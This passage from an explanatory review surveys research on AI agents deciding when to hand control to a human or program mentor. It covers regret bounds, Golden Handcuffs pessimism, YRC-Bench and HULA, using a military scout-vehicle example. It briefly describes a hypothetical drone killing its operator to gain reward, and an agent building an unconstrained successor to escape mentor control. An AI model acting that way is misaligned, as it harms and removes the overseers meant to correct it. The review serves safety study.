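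The algorithm uses a standard learning method to predict what the mentor would do, which keeps wrong actions rare. It also asks the mentor when the situation is unfamiliar, which limits how dangerous each wrong action can be. Ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, the bound on regret shrinks as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation.

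### Acting alone in familiar states

A scout that has to deliver something must do more than survive. In their 2025 extension, Plaut and colleagues bring back reward and let actions affect which states come next. There can be infinitely many states, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, where both start in the same state but then follow their own paths. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret grows with every step.

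At each step, the agent works as follows.

1. It observes the current state *s*<sub>t</sub>.
2. A learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's choices proposes an action *ã*<sub>t</sub>.
3. The agent looks through its records *X* of earlier questions for states in which the mentor chose that same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
4. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, or if there is no such record, the agent asks. It takes the mentor's action and adds the state and the action to its records.
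5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The distance in the third step is

$$\min_{(s,a)\in X,\ a=\tilde a_t}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_{t,i}-s_i)^2}$$

This is the straight-line distance between two lists of *n* numbers, though other distance measures would also work. The agent counts only records with the same action it is considering now, so a state can be very close to one it has already asked about and still be unfamiliar if the mentor chose a different action there.

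The agent also asks the mentor on a random share of steps, to gather training data for the algorithm that proposes actions. If the state is familiar, it takes the proposed action regardless of the mentor's answer, which it uses only for training. The designer imposes all these rules, whereas the Golden Handcuffs agent, a different design, has its own incentive to hand over control.

Suppose the scout describes each river crossing by the height of the water and the weight of its load, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has asked the operator for advice twice before. The operator chose the ford when the water was at 0.20 and the load at 0.50, and the bridge when the water was at 0.80 with the same load. The threshold is 0.1, the value that Plaut and colleagues' formula gives for 1,000 steps and two measurements.

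| Water, load | Proposed action | Distance to nearest record with that action | What the scout does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26, 0.52 | Ford | 0.06 | Takes the ford |
| 0.50, 0.50 | Ford | 0.30 | Asks, and the operator chooses the bridge |
| 0.55, 0.50 | Ford | 0.35 | Asks, and the operator chooses the bridge |
| 0.57, 0.50 | Bridge | 0.02 | Takes the bridge |

On the third crossing, the scout asks again, even though it asked in nearly the same state just before. It does so because the expert's earlier answer was the bridge and its learning algorithm still proposes the ford. By the fourth crossing, the algorithm proposes the bridge, so the scout can act without asking.

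The first crossing carries some risk, because the operator might have chosen the bridge this time. Local generalization now applies to what happens next, so using the old answer can change the chance of any outcome, such as the river carrying the scout away, by at most *L* times the distance. If *L* is 0.5, it adds at most about 3 percentage points to the chance of losing the scout. This is a lot for one crossing, and is acceptable only if such mistakes are rare. For a mission of a million steps, the formula lowers the threshold to 0.01 and the limit on added risk to half a percentage point.

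### What the guarantee costs

Under the same conditions on the mentor's policy and the spread of states, Plaut and colleagues proved that regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps:

$$\text{Regret} = O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Big(d\log T+\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big)\right)$$

$$\text{Questions} = O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Big(d+\frac{1}{\sigma}+\mathbb{E}[D^n]\Big)\right)$$

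Here *d* is the VC dimension, σ measures how evenly the states are spread (a larger value means more evenly), and *D* is the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits. A scout that roams more widely needs to ask more questions.

The proof that a cautious agent also earns reward relies on the agent never seeing its payoffs. Its actions therefore do not depend on them, so the limit on total damage holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. This lets Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that measure how far the agent's states drift from those the mentor would have reached. They show that if each step is worth at most one point, the agent's reward over *T* steps falls short of the mentor's by at most *T* + 1 times the total damage. With total damage of 0.02 over 1,000 steps, the shortfall is at most about 20 points.

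The guarantee's weakness is that the agent's questions become rare only slowly. The table gives Plaut and colleagues' settings for a mission of a million steps. The last column counts only the random questions asked for training, so the total number of questions is higher.

| Measurements per state | Familiarity threshold | Share of steps with a random question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% |
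| 10 | 0.28 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 93% |

With two measurements, the operator answers at least 100,000 questions, which takes about 56 hours at two seconds each. Halving the share of random questions would require a mission 64 times as long with two measurements and about four million times as long with ten.

The agent asks so many questions partly because it starts with no knowledge. Plaut and colleagues expect that recordings made in advance could significantly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole range of states by asking. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The theorem shows that asking can work in principle, but experiments are needed to find out whether it helps a trained agent in an unfamiliar place.

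Unlike Kosoy's agent, Plaut and colleagues' agent can handle states it will never see twice and does not need a list of possible environments. The tradeoff is that it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent eventually does about as well as the best policy.

### Mentors who make mistakes

A human operator acting as mentor is sometimes wrong. Neither version of Plaut and colleagues' theorem requires a perfect mentor, but an agent that matches a bad mentor performs badly too. If the mentor has a 60% chance of surviving the mission, so does an agent with zero regret. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues say that any high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use the agent at all.

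The theorems handle inconsistency less well, because they assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class. A tired operator who gives two different answers in the same state violates that assumption. The familiar-state rule can also spread a single mistake. If the operator once chooses the ford by accident, the agent keeps that record permanently and treats the ford as a familiar choice in every state within the threshold distance, as long as its learning algorithm also proposes it. Kosoy's agent is also at risk, because it treats any action the adviser takes as evidence that the action is safe.

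An agent could learn to correct for its expert's errors. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study a program that makes numerical forecasts and can buy a second forecast from one of several experts. Their example is a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always predicts temperatures that are too high. Its forecasts may be worth the fee only if the program subtracts this error.

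The program fixes its correction before it buys the answer and then computes

$$\hat Y = M + \Delta(M-h)$$

where *h* is its own forecast, *M* is the expert's and Δ is the correction, which depends on how far the two disagree. In the experiments, Δ had four adjustable coefficients, enough to remove a constant error, rescale the answer and treat large disagreements differently from small ones.

The program has to decide whether an expert is worth asking while it is still learning to correct that expert. Early results look poor because the correction is unfinished, so a simple program might stop asking an expert who would later have been useful. Montreuil and colleagues calculate how large the total error from unfinished correction can be, and make the program rate new experts more favorably to allow for it. They prove that over *T* rounds, the program's total extra loss, compared with an ideal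 program that knows all the relevant probabilities, grows no faster than about √*T* log(*T* + 1), so the average extra loss per round approaches zero.

The tests compared the method with seven others that use answers unchanged, on one synthetic and three weather data sets. On each data set, its cost, including fees, was 2% to 7% lower than that of the best alternative. On the data from Jena and Delhi it bought an answer in every scored round, so its lower cost there did not come from skipping questions. In a separate test on the Jena data, the share of rounds in which it bought an answer fell from 96% to 0.1% as the fee rose fiftyfold.

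This is only a partial answer to the problem of a mistaken mentor. The experts in these tests were programs or simulated sensors, every error did limited harm, and the program received the true outcome after every round, even when it had not asked. A scout could use the method if its operator always underestimated river depths by 20 centimetres from aerial pictures, because it could measure the depth on each safe crossing and adjust. It could not learn in this way that the operator overlooks a certain type of mine, because the first outcome that revealed the error would also destroy the scout. Nor could it correct a report of "no mine" by adding a fixed amount, as it could with a depth estimate.

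### When distance misleads

The familiar-state rule works only if a small distance means a small difference in danger. This is plausible for water levels but much less so for camera pictures. Suppose the scout's state is a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. A tripwire changes five pixels by 0.5, so the distance between pictures of the road with and without it is 1.1. If the sun comes out and every pixel gets brighter by 0.05, the distance is 5. The agent would treat the sunny road as over four times as unfamiliar as the road with the tripwire.

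The number of pixels alone is a problem. With 10,000 measurements and a million steps, an agent following Plaut and colleagues' formula asks the expert at random on more than 99.9% of steps.

Plaut and colleagues reply that the measurements can be any description of the situation. In their example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, size alone would be a poor description, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The agent only needs a tool that measures how far the current state is from the nearest relevant record, and doesn't need to know this better description or the constant *L*.

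As they acknowledge, the difficulty now lies in building the tool. Their proof requires it to measure distances perfectly, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem. The assumption about distance can be dropped, but something has to replace it. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues consider payoffs of 1 when the agent does what the mentor would do and 0 otherwise. The agent must then never make a mistake, and they prove that this cannot be guaranteed even if the mentor's policy is simple and the situations are spread out.

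Even with a perfect tool, the guarantee does not cover a scout that cannot observe the river's height, because Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can observe everything that matters.

### Without a mentor

The operator may be asleep, busy with other vehicles or cut off by jamming. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study what an agent can learn when it has nobody to ask but can always do nothing. In each situation, the agent either abstains, which earns 0 points, or commits, which means following a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The existing policy works well in one completely familiar situation, and the reward from committing changes by at most *L* points per unit of distance from there. When the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

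They proved that an agent must consider how unfamiliar a situation is before trying anything. Suppose the distance from familiar conditions is 1 half of the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 4 an eighth of the time and so on. Very large distances are rare, but the average distance is infinite. If the reward falls steadily with distance, an agent that always commits on its first step has an infinite expected loss on that step. Many standard algorithms for choosing among a few actions begin by trying every action once, so they would also have an infinite expected loss.

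Their other impossibility result shows that caution cannot always help. Suppose every situation lies at a distance of 1,000, on a mission of 1,000 steps with *L* = 1, and committing either earns 1 point every time or loses 999. An agent that tries it once may lose 999 points, and an agent that never tries may miss 1,000. As in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent has no safe way to find out which case it is in, so every strategy has a large expected regret in at least one of them.

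Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius of ln *T*. It always abstains outside the region. It divides the inside into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show, with high confidence, that committing there loses points on average. From then on it abstains in that cube. Apart from constants, the regret is at most

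$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\bar\nu(\ln T)$$

where the last factor is the probability that a situation lies outside the region. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region, and the second is the reward the agent gives up by staying out of everything else. If 5% of situations lie outside on a mission of a million steps, the agent gives up as much as 50,000 points. For any fixed distribution of situations, the average regret per step still approaches zero.

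The assumptions are hard to meet in war. The situations must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but an enemy who adapts would change it. The designer must also know *L* in advance, and abstaining must be safe. A scout can safely stop on a quiet road, but stopping under artillery fire may be its most dangerous option.

Liaw and Plaut also note that no single error in their model is permanent in every case. A loss of 1,000 points ruins a mission of 1,000 steps, but the agent can recover from it over a million steps. The algorithm relies on being able to recover, because it can rule out a cube only after committing there at least once. A scout may hit a mine on that one attempt.

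## Giving the agent a reason to ask

If an agent loses points whenever its operator refuses permission, the operator is an obstacle to a higher score. A hypothetical scenario from the US Air Force illustrates this flaw in reward design. In it, a drone earned points for destroying air-defence sites and killed its operator because the operator sometimes told it not to. News sites such as DroneXL (2023) reported the scenario in June 2023 as a simulation that had been run, but it never took place. Demarest (2023) reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* that the Air Force called the story a hypothetical thought experiment.

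Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent that has a lot to lose because it gives some probability to rewards far worse than any it has received. This makes unfamiliar plans look risky. When even its best plan looks bad enough, a trusted mentor, either a person or a program, takes over. The title refers to a business term for pay so good that an employee cannot afford to leave.

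### Disasters the agent cannot rule out

The agent does not know how its environment works, so it keeps a list of possible worlds. Each world ν predicts what will follow from each action, and each has a weight *w*, which is the probability that this world is the real one. The agent combines their predictions into a weighted average called a Bayesian mixture:

$$\xi(e \mid a) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e \mid a)$$

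Here *a* is a sequence of actions and *e* is the sequence of observations and rewards that follows. The list contains every world that a computer program can describe, and each extra bit in a world's description halves its starting weight. After every step, the agent multiplies each world's weight by the probability of the latest result in that world, then rescales the weights.

The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the worlds on the list can give rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a number the designer chooses. If *L* is 1,000, even a reward of 0 is close to the top of the range, so the agent has little to gain from a new plan.

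Suppose the scout vehicle has always taken the detour and never the unmapped riverbed. One world on its list is the real one. Another is identical until a vehicle enters the riverbed, after which every reward is −*L*. Even ten thousand safe trips on the detour can't help the scout tell these worlds apart, because the detour gives the same results in both. The trips do make the detour look safer, since a world in which each detour has a 1% chance of ending in disaster loses over 99% of its weight, relative to the real world, after 500 safe trips.

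The Golden Handcuffs agent's list has an imagined disaster for every event a program can recognize, including events nobody has thought of, so the designer does not have to know about the riverbed. In the earlier mine example, someone had to think of mines and set a penalty of 100 for hitting one.

### When the scout hands over control

A plan's value is the average reward per step the agent expects from it, with later rewards counting less. The agent follows the plan with the highest value under the mixture. If that value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action, and the agent then checks the value again.

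In an invented example, the scout earns 0.6 points per step on the detour and 0.9 in the riverbed. It estimates the probability of permanent disaster at 0.1% on the detour and 2% in the riverbed. If *r* is the reward per step, *p* the probability of disaster and *L* the penalty for disaster, a plan is worth (1 − *p*)*r* − *pL*. With *L* = 10, the riverbed is worth 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.02 × 10 ≈ 0.68.

| Imagined loss *L* | Value of detour | Value of riverbed | Both routes open | Detour closed by a flood |
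|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.68 | Takes the riverbed | Takes the riverbed |
| 1,000 | −0.40 | −19.1 | Takes the detour | Hands over to the operator |

The larger loss makes the riverbed look terrible, but the scout does not hand over while the detour is open, because that decision depends only on the value of its best plan. The scout chooses the riverbed if *L* is below about 15 and the detour if *L* is between 15 and 1,600. Above 1,600 it hands over even on its usual road, until enough safe trips under the operator's control have reduced the 0.1%.

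The table leaves out the option of standing still. Suppose this earns 0 points, and the scout has done it so often that the scout estimates the probability of disaster at below 0.1%. With *L* = 1,000, standing still is then worth more than −1, so when the flood closes the detour, the scout waits instead of handing over. The trigger works only if every available plan, including standing still, looks bad.

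The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, which can get a parked scout moving again. At step *t*, if no mentor is in control, a random mentor takes over with probability *t*<sup>−1/3</sup> and keeps control for ln *t*/(6(1 − γ)) steps. These periods teach the agent about good strategies it would not have tried. They slowly become rarer. With γ = 0.99, which makes the agent look about 100 steps ahead, mentors control about 70% of steps around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion. The schedule does not depend on whether the operator is busy.

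The agent's own calculations give it a reason to avoid strange plans, but the designer adds the handover as a rule. When the agent compares plans, it assumes that it will stay in control forever, so it never counts a handover as a loss and has no reason to prevent one. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent might still create a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who takes over from the original may be unable to stop the successor.

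Vandenhof instead penalizes the agent for each question. Such an agent does not ask if it badly underestimates the danger, whereas a large *L* makes even a small remaining doubt matter. However, the Golden Handcuffs agent does not account for the operator's time. If its designer added such a penalty to its reward and let the agent consider it when planning, the agent would again have a reason to avoid its operator.

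### What the guarantees cover

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened. Let *E* be such an event, and let *K(E)* be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell from the agent's record whether *E* has just occurred. They proved that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

the agent never causes *E* before a mentor does. The constant *C* is the same for every event. An attack on the operator is one such event, provided that no mentor would attack the operator either. The mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas the human in Abel and colleagues' lava grid has to recognize every dangerous one.

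The proof relies on a limit on value. If every plan has at least a probability *p* of leading to permanent disaster, the best plan is worth at most

$$(1-p) - pL = 1-(L+1)\,p$$

This is −1 or less if *p* is at least 2/(*L* + 1). With *L* = 1,000, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger a handover. The same limit applies to single actions. If *E* has a short enough description, any action that would complete it is worth −1 or less. The agent acts for itself only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never takes an action that would complete such an *E*.

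A mentor may have to do something safely more than once before the agent can do it itself. After the operator has driven down the riverbed once, the list still contains worlds in which disaster follows the second or third trip. If *L* is 1,000 times the minimum in the formula, mentors have to cause *E* at least 36 times before the agent can.

Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the *L* that the guarantee requires, so complicated events need a very large *L*. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an *L* above 10<sup>30</sup>, even if *C* is zero. The description also has to work on the agent's raw data, and a program that can recognize an attack on a person in camera images would probably need far more than 100 bits.

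Raising *L* also weakens the limit on how often the agent hands over for safety. The expected number of such steps is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

where *w*<sub>μ</sub> is the starting weight of the real world. If the real world takes 100 bits to describe, *L* is 1,000 and γ is 0.99, the limit is about 7 million steps, however long the mission lasts. With an *L* of 10<sup>30</sup>, it is close to 10<sup>34</sup>.

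Ebtekar and Cohen also proved that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The number of exceptions in *T* steps grows slightly faster than *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. But unlike Plaut and colleagues, they compare the agent and mentor from the agent's current state, so an agent already in a trap can still meet this standard. The Golden Handcuffs agent therefore relies on the safety guarantee to keep it out of traps.

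That guarantee in turn depends on mentors being able to act safely in whatever situation the agent leaves them. An operator who takes over halfway across a flooded ford, for example, may have no safe action left. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this problem is still open.

### The earlier pessimistic agent

Golden Handcuffs simplifies an idea from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). Cohen and Hutter's agent also keeps a weighted list of worlds, but it judges each plan by the lowest expected reward in any world on a shortlist. To make the shortlist, it adds worlds, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β.

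Suppose β is 95% and the scout's list contains three worlds. In the most probable, weighted 90%, both routes are safe. In the second, weighted 6%, the riverbed leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the third, weighted 4%, the riverbed is safe. The first two add up to 96%, so they form the shortlist. The riverbed's worst case on that shortlist is 0, so the scout takes the detour. If the 6% and 4% were swapped, the dangerous world would drop off the shortlist and the scout would drive into the riverbed. The Golden Handcuffs agent counts every world in proportion to its weight, with no such cutoff.

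Cohen and Hutter's agent also has a different rule for asking. It picks a world at random according to the weights, picks a model of the mentor in the same way, and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. It lets the mentor act if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if the worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking approaches zero. They also proved that the agent "respects precedent": with a probability of at least

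$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w_\mu}$$

it never causes the event *E* for the first time. The constant *c*<sub>E</sub> compares the weight of a world in which disaster follows *E* with the weight of the real world. If *c*<sub>E</sub> is a thousandth and the real world starts with a weight of one in a million, reducing the risk to 1% requires a β of 99.999999999%.

The requirement is less extreme if a mentor controls the agent at first, because the agent gives the real world more weight as evidence comes in. At a weight of one half, a β of 99.9995% is enough. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety condition does not depend on this weight. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, they also allow several mentors and show how quickly performance improves.

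### If the predictor is learned

Nobody can build the ideal Golden Handcuffs agent, because no program can compute its mixture exactly. Restricting the mixture to worlds that a program can simulate quickly makes the calculation possible but still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate the ideal predictor, but they have not yet tested the agent in experiments.

An approximate predictor may hand over at the wrong moment. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, calculated how much error the decision can tolerate on missions of a fixed length. Let *F* be the ideal value of the best plan and θ the threshold for handing over. The ideal and learned agents make the same decision if

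$$|F - \theta| > (L+1)\,b + \zeta$$

Here *b* is a limit on how far the learned predictor's probabilities can be from the ideal ones under any plan the agent considers. The other error, ζ, arises if the agent does not find the best plan.

Suppose the scout's planning is perfect and its probabilities are off by at most 0.1 percentage points. With *L* = 1,000, the margin is about 1. When the flood closes the detour, the best plan is worth −19.1, far below the threshold of −1, so the learned agent also hands over. When both routes are open, the best plan is worth −0.40, which is only 0.6 above the threshold. That gap is smaller than the margin, so the learned agent may hand over unnecessarily. With *L* = 10, the margin is only 0.011. A larger imagined loss makes the agent more cautious, but it also magnifies the effect of errors in its predictions.

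A designer can raise the threshold by (*L* + 1)*b* to ensure that the learned agent hands over whenever the ideal agent would. In the example, this moves the threshold from −1 to about 0, so a scout that correctly values the detour at −0.40 would hand over on its usual road.

The predictor is likely to be least accurate where the scout most needs help. A small average error in training can hide a large error in rare situations. If a situation comes up in one training mission in 10,000, Suwandi's limit on the error in the probabilities can be 100 times as loose for that situation as for training as a whole, and there is no limit for situations that never came up in training.

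Planning can also steer an agent towards its predictor's mistakes. In an example adapted from Suwandi, the scout's route has 20 forks with two choices each. If the scout turns at random during training, it takes any particular route about once in a million missions. Every route but one succeeds half the time, and the predictor predicts this correctly. The remaining route succeeds 25% of the time, but the predictor predicts 75%. The mistake barely affects the average error in training, yet the scout chooses that route because it has the highest predicted success rate.

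An agent that hands over to the expert at the right moments can still act unsafely in between. In another example, the agent has two actions and considers two worlds equally likely. Each action succeeds in only one of the worlds, and a different one for each action. The ideal agent rates them equally and takes the first, but a tiny error leads the learned agent to take the second. Neither hands over, because both actions look acceptable. If the first action is the one that works, the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned agent always fails. Suwandi notes that this does not contradict Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, which is about the ideal agent, but a learned version would need a separate guarantee for the actions it takes on its own.

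### Good surprises and bad ones

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent does not distinguish between good and bad novelty. With *L* = 1,000, the scout never tries the riverbed unless an operator drives there first. With *L* = 10, it tries the riverbed at once, despite the 2% chance of disaster. No choice of *L* makes it try safe riverbeds and avoid mined ones, because it has no evidence about which ones are mined.

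The agent may never achieve a result that requires more skill than any mentor has. More adventurous mentors could help, but someone would first have to verify that they are safe. Extreme pessimism can also make an agent worse overall. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which agents that always planned for the worst possible result did more harm than good.

A moderately pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a coin to choose between two actions, one worth 1 point and the other half a point. They prove that the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. They also argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent can act on any pattern it is more than 99% confident in, and that people often overlook such patterns. The scout might notice, for example, that the ford is always passable two days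 after rain, and plan its crossings better than its operators do.

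## Deciding when to ask in an unfamiliar environment

Nobody can build the ideal Golden Handcuffs agent, so a real agent has to base its decision to ask on signals it can compute in a fraction of a second, such as how close its two best options are. A signal that works in training may fail in a new environment. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench (Yield and Request Control), a set of tests that measures how well such signals work in new environments.

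### An expert the agent has never met

In each test, two policies share one body, such as a robot arm or a video-game character. The novice has mastered its task in the training environment. The expert does well in the test environment, which is different. A third policy, the coordination policy μ, decides at every step which of them acts:

$$x_t \sim \mu\big(s_t,\ \phi(\pi_n, s_t)\big), \qquad x_t \in \{\text{novice},\ \text{expert}\}$$

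Here *s* is the state, π<sub>n</sub> is the novice's policy, and φ is information from inside the novice's network, such as its scores for the available actions. The coordination policy receives no information about the expert's reasoning. It can hand control to the expert and take it back.

The designer must choose the coordination policy before the expert or the test environment is available. For example, the scout vehicle might train in open country and first work with its operator in a ruined town.

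YRC-Bench has 19 environments. Three are small grid worlds. In one, the novice learns to find a key and unlock a door on a 5 × 5 grid and is tested on an 8 × 8 grid. Eleven are video games in which the novice trains on easy levels and is tested on hard ones. The other five are simulated robot-arm tasks, such as stacking blocks, where the test introduces new colours and shapes. All the experts are programs. Danesh and colleagues trained the grid and game experts in the test environment until the experts stopped improving, and used hand-written rules for the robot-arm experts.

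Each step under the expert's control has a price. The reward at step *t* is

$$r_t = R(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\,\bar R\;\mathbf{1}[x_t = \text{expert}]$$

where *R̄* is the average reward per step that the expert earns when it does the whole task, and α is a number from 0 to 1. (Danesh and colleagues print the formula without the last factor, but their description implies it.) With α at 1, an agent that always hands over scores about zero.

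Suppose the expert earns 10 points on a 20-step route, so *R̄* is 0.5. The table compares three ways of using *R̄*, with invented results.

| Strategy | Points earned | Steps under the expert | Score at α = 0 | At α = 0.4 | At α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Always asks | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Asks at five hard steps | 9 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 6.5 |

Nobody knows in advance what an operator's time will be worth, so the benchmark tests several values of α and combines the scores into one number, the area under their curve. The formula treats five separate interruptions the same as one five-step handover, although the separate interruptions would tire a person much more.

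### Rehearsing with a weaker novice

Most methods for deciding when to ask use a threshold, and the best threshold depends on test conditions that the designer cannot see. Danesh and colleagues address this by simulating the test in the training environment, where the agent plays the expert and a weaker agent asks it for help.

| Role | In the test | In the rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | The trained novice | A weaker copy with less training |
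| Expert | An expert unknown to the novice | The trained novice |
| Environment | Unfamiliar | The training environment |

For the robot-arm tasks, the weaker copy learned from 10 demonstrations instead of 100. The designer tries each candidate threshold in the rehearsal and keeps the one that scores best.

The rehearsal is useful only if the weaker copy struggles about as much in training as the real novice will in the test. Designers therefore need to know the novice's average score in the test environment. An army could measure the scout's average score by sending it into the ruined town alone several times, but asking for advice is meant to avoid that risk.

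Danesh and colleagues also left out environments where they could not make the weaker copy bad enough, and they had found that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of those. The results from the remaining 19 environments may therefore overstate how well the rehearsal works.

### Which signals of doubt worked

The simplest signals come from the novice's own network. For each action *i* it produces a raw score *z*<sub>i</sub>, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

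$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The agent can hand over to the expert when the highest raw score is low, when the highest probability is low, or when the top two probabilities are close together. It can also use the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly, or the energy, which combines all the raw scores. These signals need only one network and no further learning, unlike the disagreement between heads that students used during training.

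A different method, Deep SVDD, measures how unusual a situation is. It trains a second network to map familiar inputs close to a central point, and the agent hands over to the expert when the network maps a new input far from that point. This resembles the familiar-state rule from the proofs about mentors, except that the network learns the measure of distance.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods, counting variants, and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Methods tuned in the rehearsal came first in 14 environments, and fixed rules such as always asking, never asking or tossing a coin at each step came first in the other 5.

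Asking at random, with a probability tuned in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Random asking can do well on average if the novice is mediocre throughout the task, because then the expert's help is useful almost anywhere. It would be a bad choice for a scout whose danger is concentrated at one mined junction, because a scout that asks at 10% of junctions would drive past that one without asking 90% of the time.

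To estimate the best possible result, Danesh and colleagues trained a coordination policy directly in the test environment with the real expert. This "oracle" would not be available in practice. Other methods came close to it in only three environments:

- In the locked-door grid, the highest raw score worked best. The expert stepped in before the novice made costly mistakes in the sequence of key, door and goal.
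- In a grid with lava, both Deep SVDD and the gap between the top two probabilities came close. Danesh and colleagues think the lethal lava separates confident moves from uncertain ones clearly.
- In Climber, a video game about getting to the top of a level, signals based on the network's scores were statistically as good as the oracle. The agent dealt with difficult but familiar obstacles itself and left new kinds of gap to the expert.

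The ordinary methods did worst on the robot-arm tasks. In packing pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest version of the oracle scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method scored 0.73. The oracle led by at least 21% in sorting piles and at least 40% in stacking a pyramid of blocks.

Choosing thresholds with full access to the test conditions helped noticeably in only two games, so tuning was not the main problem. Replacing the method with the oracle's, while still choosing among candidates in the rehearsal, brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. A single threshold on a single number therefore seems too simple a rule for deciding when to ask.

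Signals based on the network's scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. This is weak evidence against the general approach of detecting unfamiliar situations, because Danesh and colleagues tested only one detector and left its settings at their defaults. Their appendix also describes the agent as handing over when the anomaly score is low, which would be backwards. If the code does the same, the comparison is unfair to Deep SVDD.

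### Why an agent can be sure and wrong

A network's probabilities depend on the differences between its raw scores, and those differences don't necessarily shrink in unfamiliar territory. Suppose the scout has two actions, driving on and stopping. On its training roads, more tyre tracks meant a safer road, so the network raises the score for driving on by 0.2 relative to stopping for every track. On the busiest training road, which had 10 tracks, the difference is 2 and the probability of driving on is 88%.

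Then the scout reaches a road where an armoured column has left 40 tracks and the enemy has since laid mines. The lead is now 8, which gives a probability of 99.97%. A scout that asks whenever its confidence is below 90% would ask on the training road but drive into the minefield without asking. The network has extended a pattern far beyond the data that supported it, and its confidence has grown with the distance from that data.

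Training rewards the novice only for good actions, so it also gives the novice little incentive to learn the limits of its knowledge. In 15 of the 19 environments, the oracle did better with access to the raw observations than with only the novice's internal features. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a novice trained only to act alone does not acquire useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty.

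If an agent hands over to the expert whenever its confidence is low, the only mistakes it still makes by itself are those it makes with high confidence. A scout's log could therefore show high confidence at every junction it crossed alone, even if the last crossing ended in an explosion.

### Asking when the outcome could go either way

An earlier agent, HULA (Human-in-the-loop Uncertainty-aware Learning Agent), asks an expert for help when the variance of its return, the total future reward, is above a threshold. Singi, He and colleagues introduced it in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They reasoned that an expert is most useful where the agent alone might do either very well or very badly.

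The variance is the average of the squared return minus the square of the average return. Q-learning already estimates the average, *Q*. HULA adds a second estimate, *M*, for the average of the square. The return *G* from one step is the immediate reward *r* plus the discounted return *G*′ from the next step, so its square is

$$G^2 = (r+\gamma G')^2 = r^2 + 2\gamma r\,G' + \gamma^2 G'^2$$

The agent does not know *G*′ yet, but it has estimates of both its average and its average square. After every step, it therefore moves *M* part of the way towards

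$$r^2 + 2\gamma r\,Q(s',a') + \gamma^2 M(s',a')$$

where *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the best-looking action there. This has the same form as the Bellman update that Q-learning uses for the average. (Singi and colleagues print the middle term without *r*, apparently by mistake.) The variance is then *M* − *Q*².

The possibly mined shortcut from the first section earns 10 points on 90% of trips and −100 on the rest, for an average of −1. The average squared reward is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090, so the variance is 1,089. One step earlier, the scout must first drive a stretch of road that loses it 1 point. With γ = 1, *Q* is −2 and *M* is 1 + 2 + 1,090 = 1,093, so the variance is again 1,089. The scout can therefore detect the risk before it reaches the shortcut. The detour always earns 4 points, so its variance is zero.

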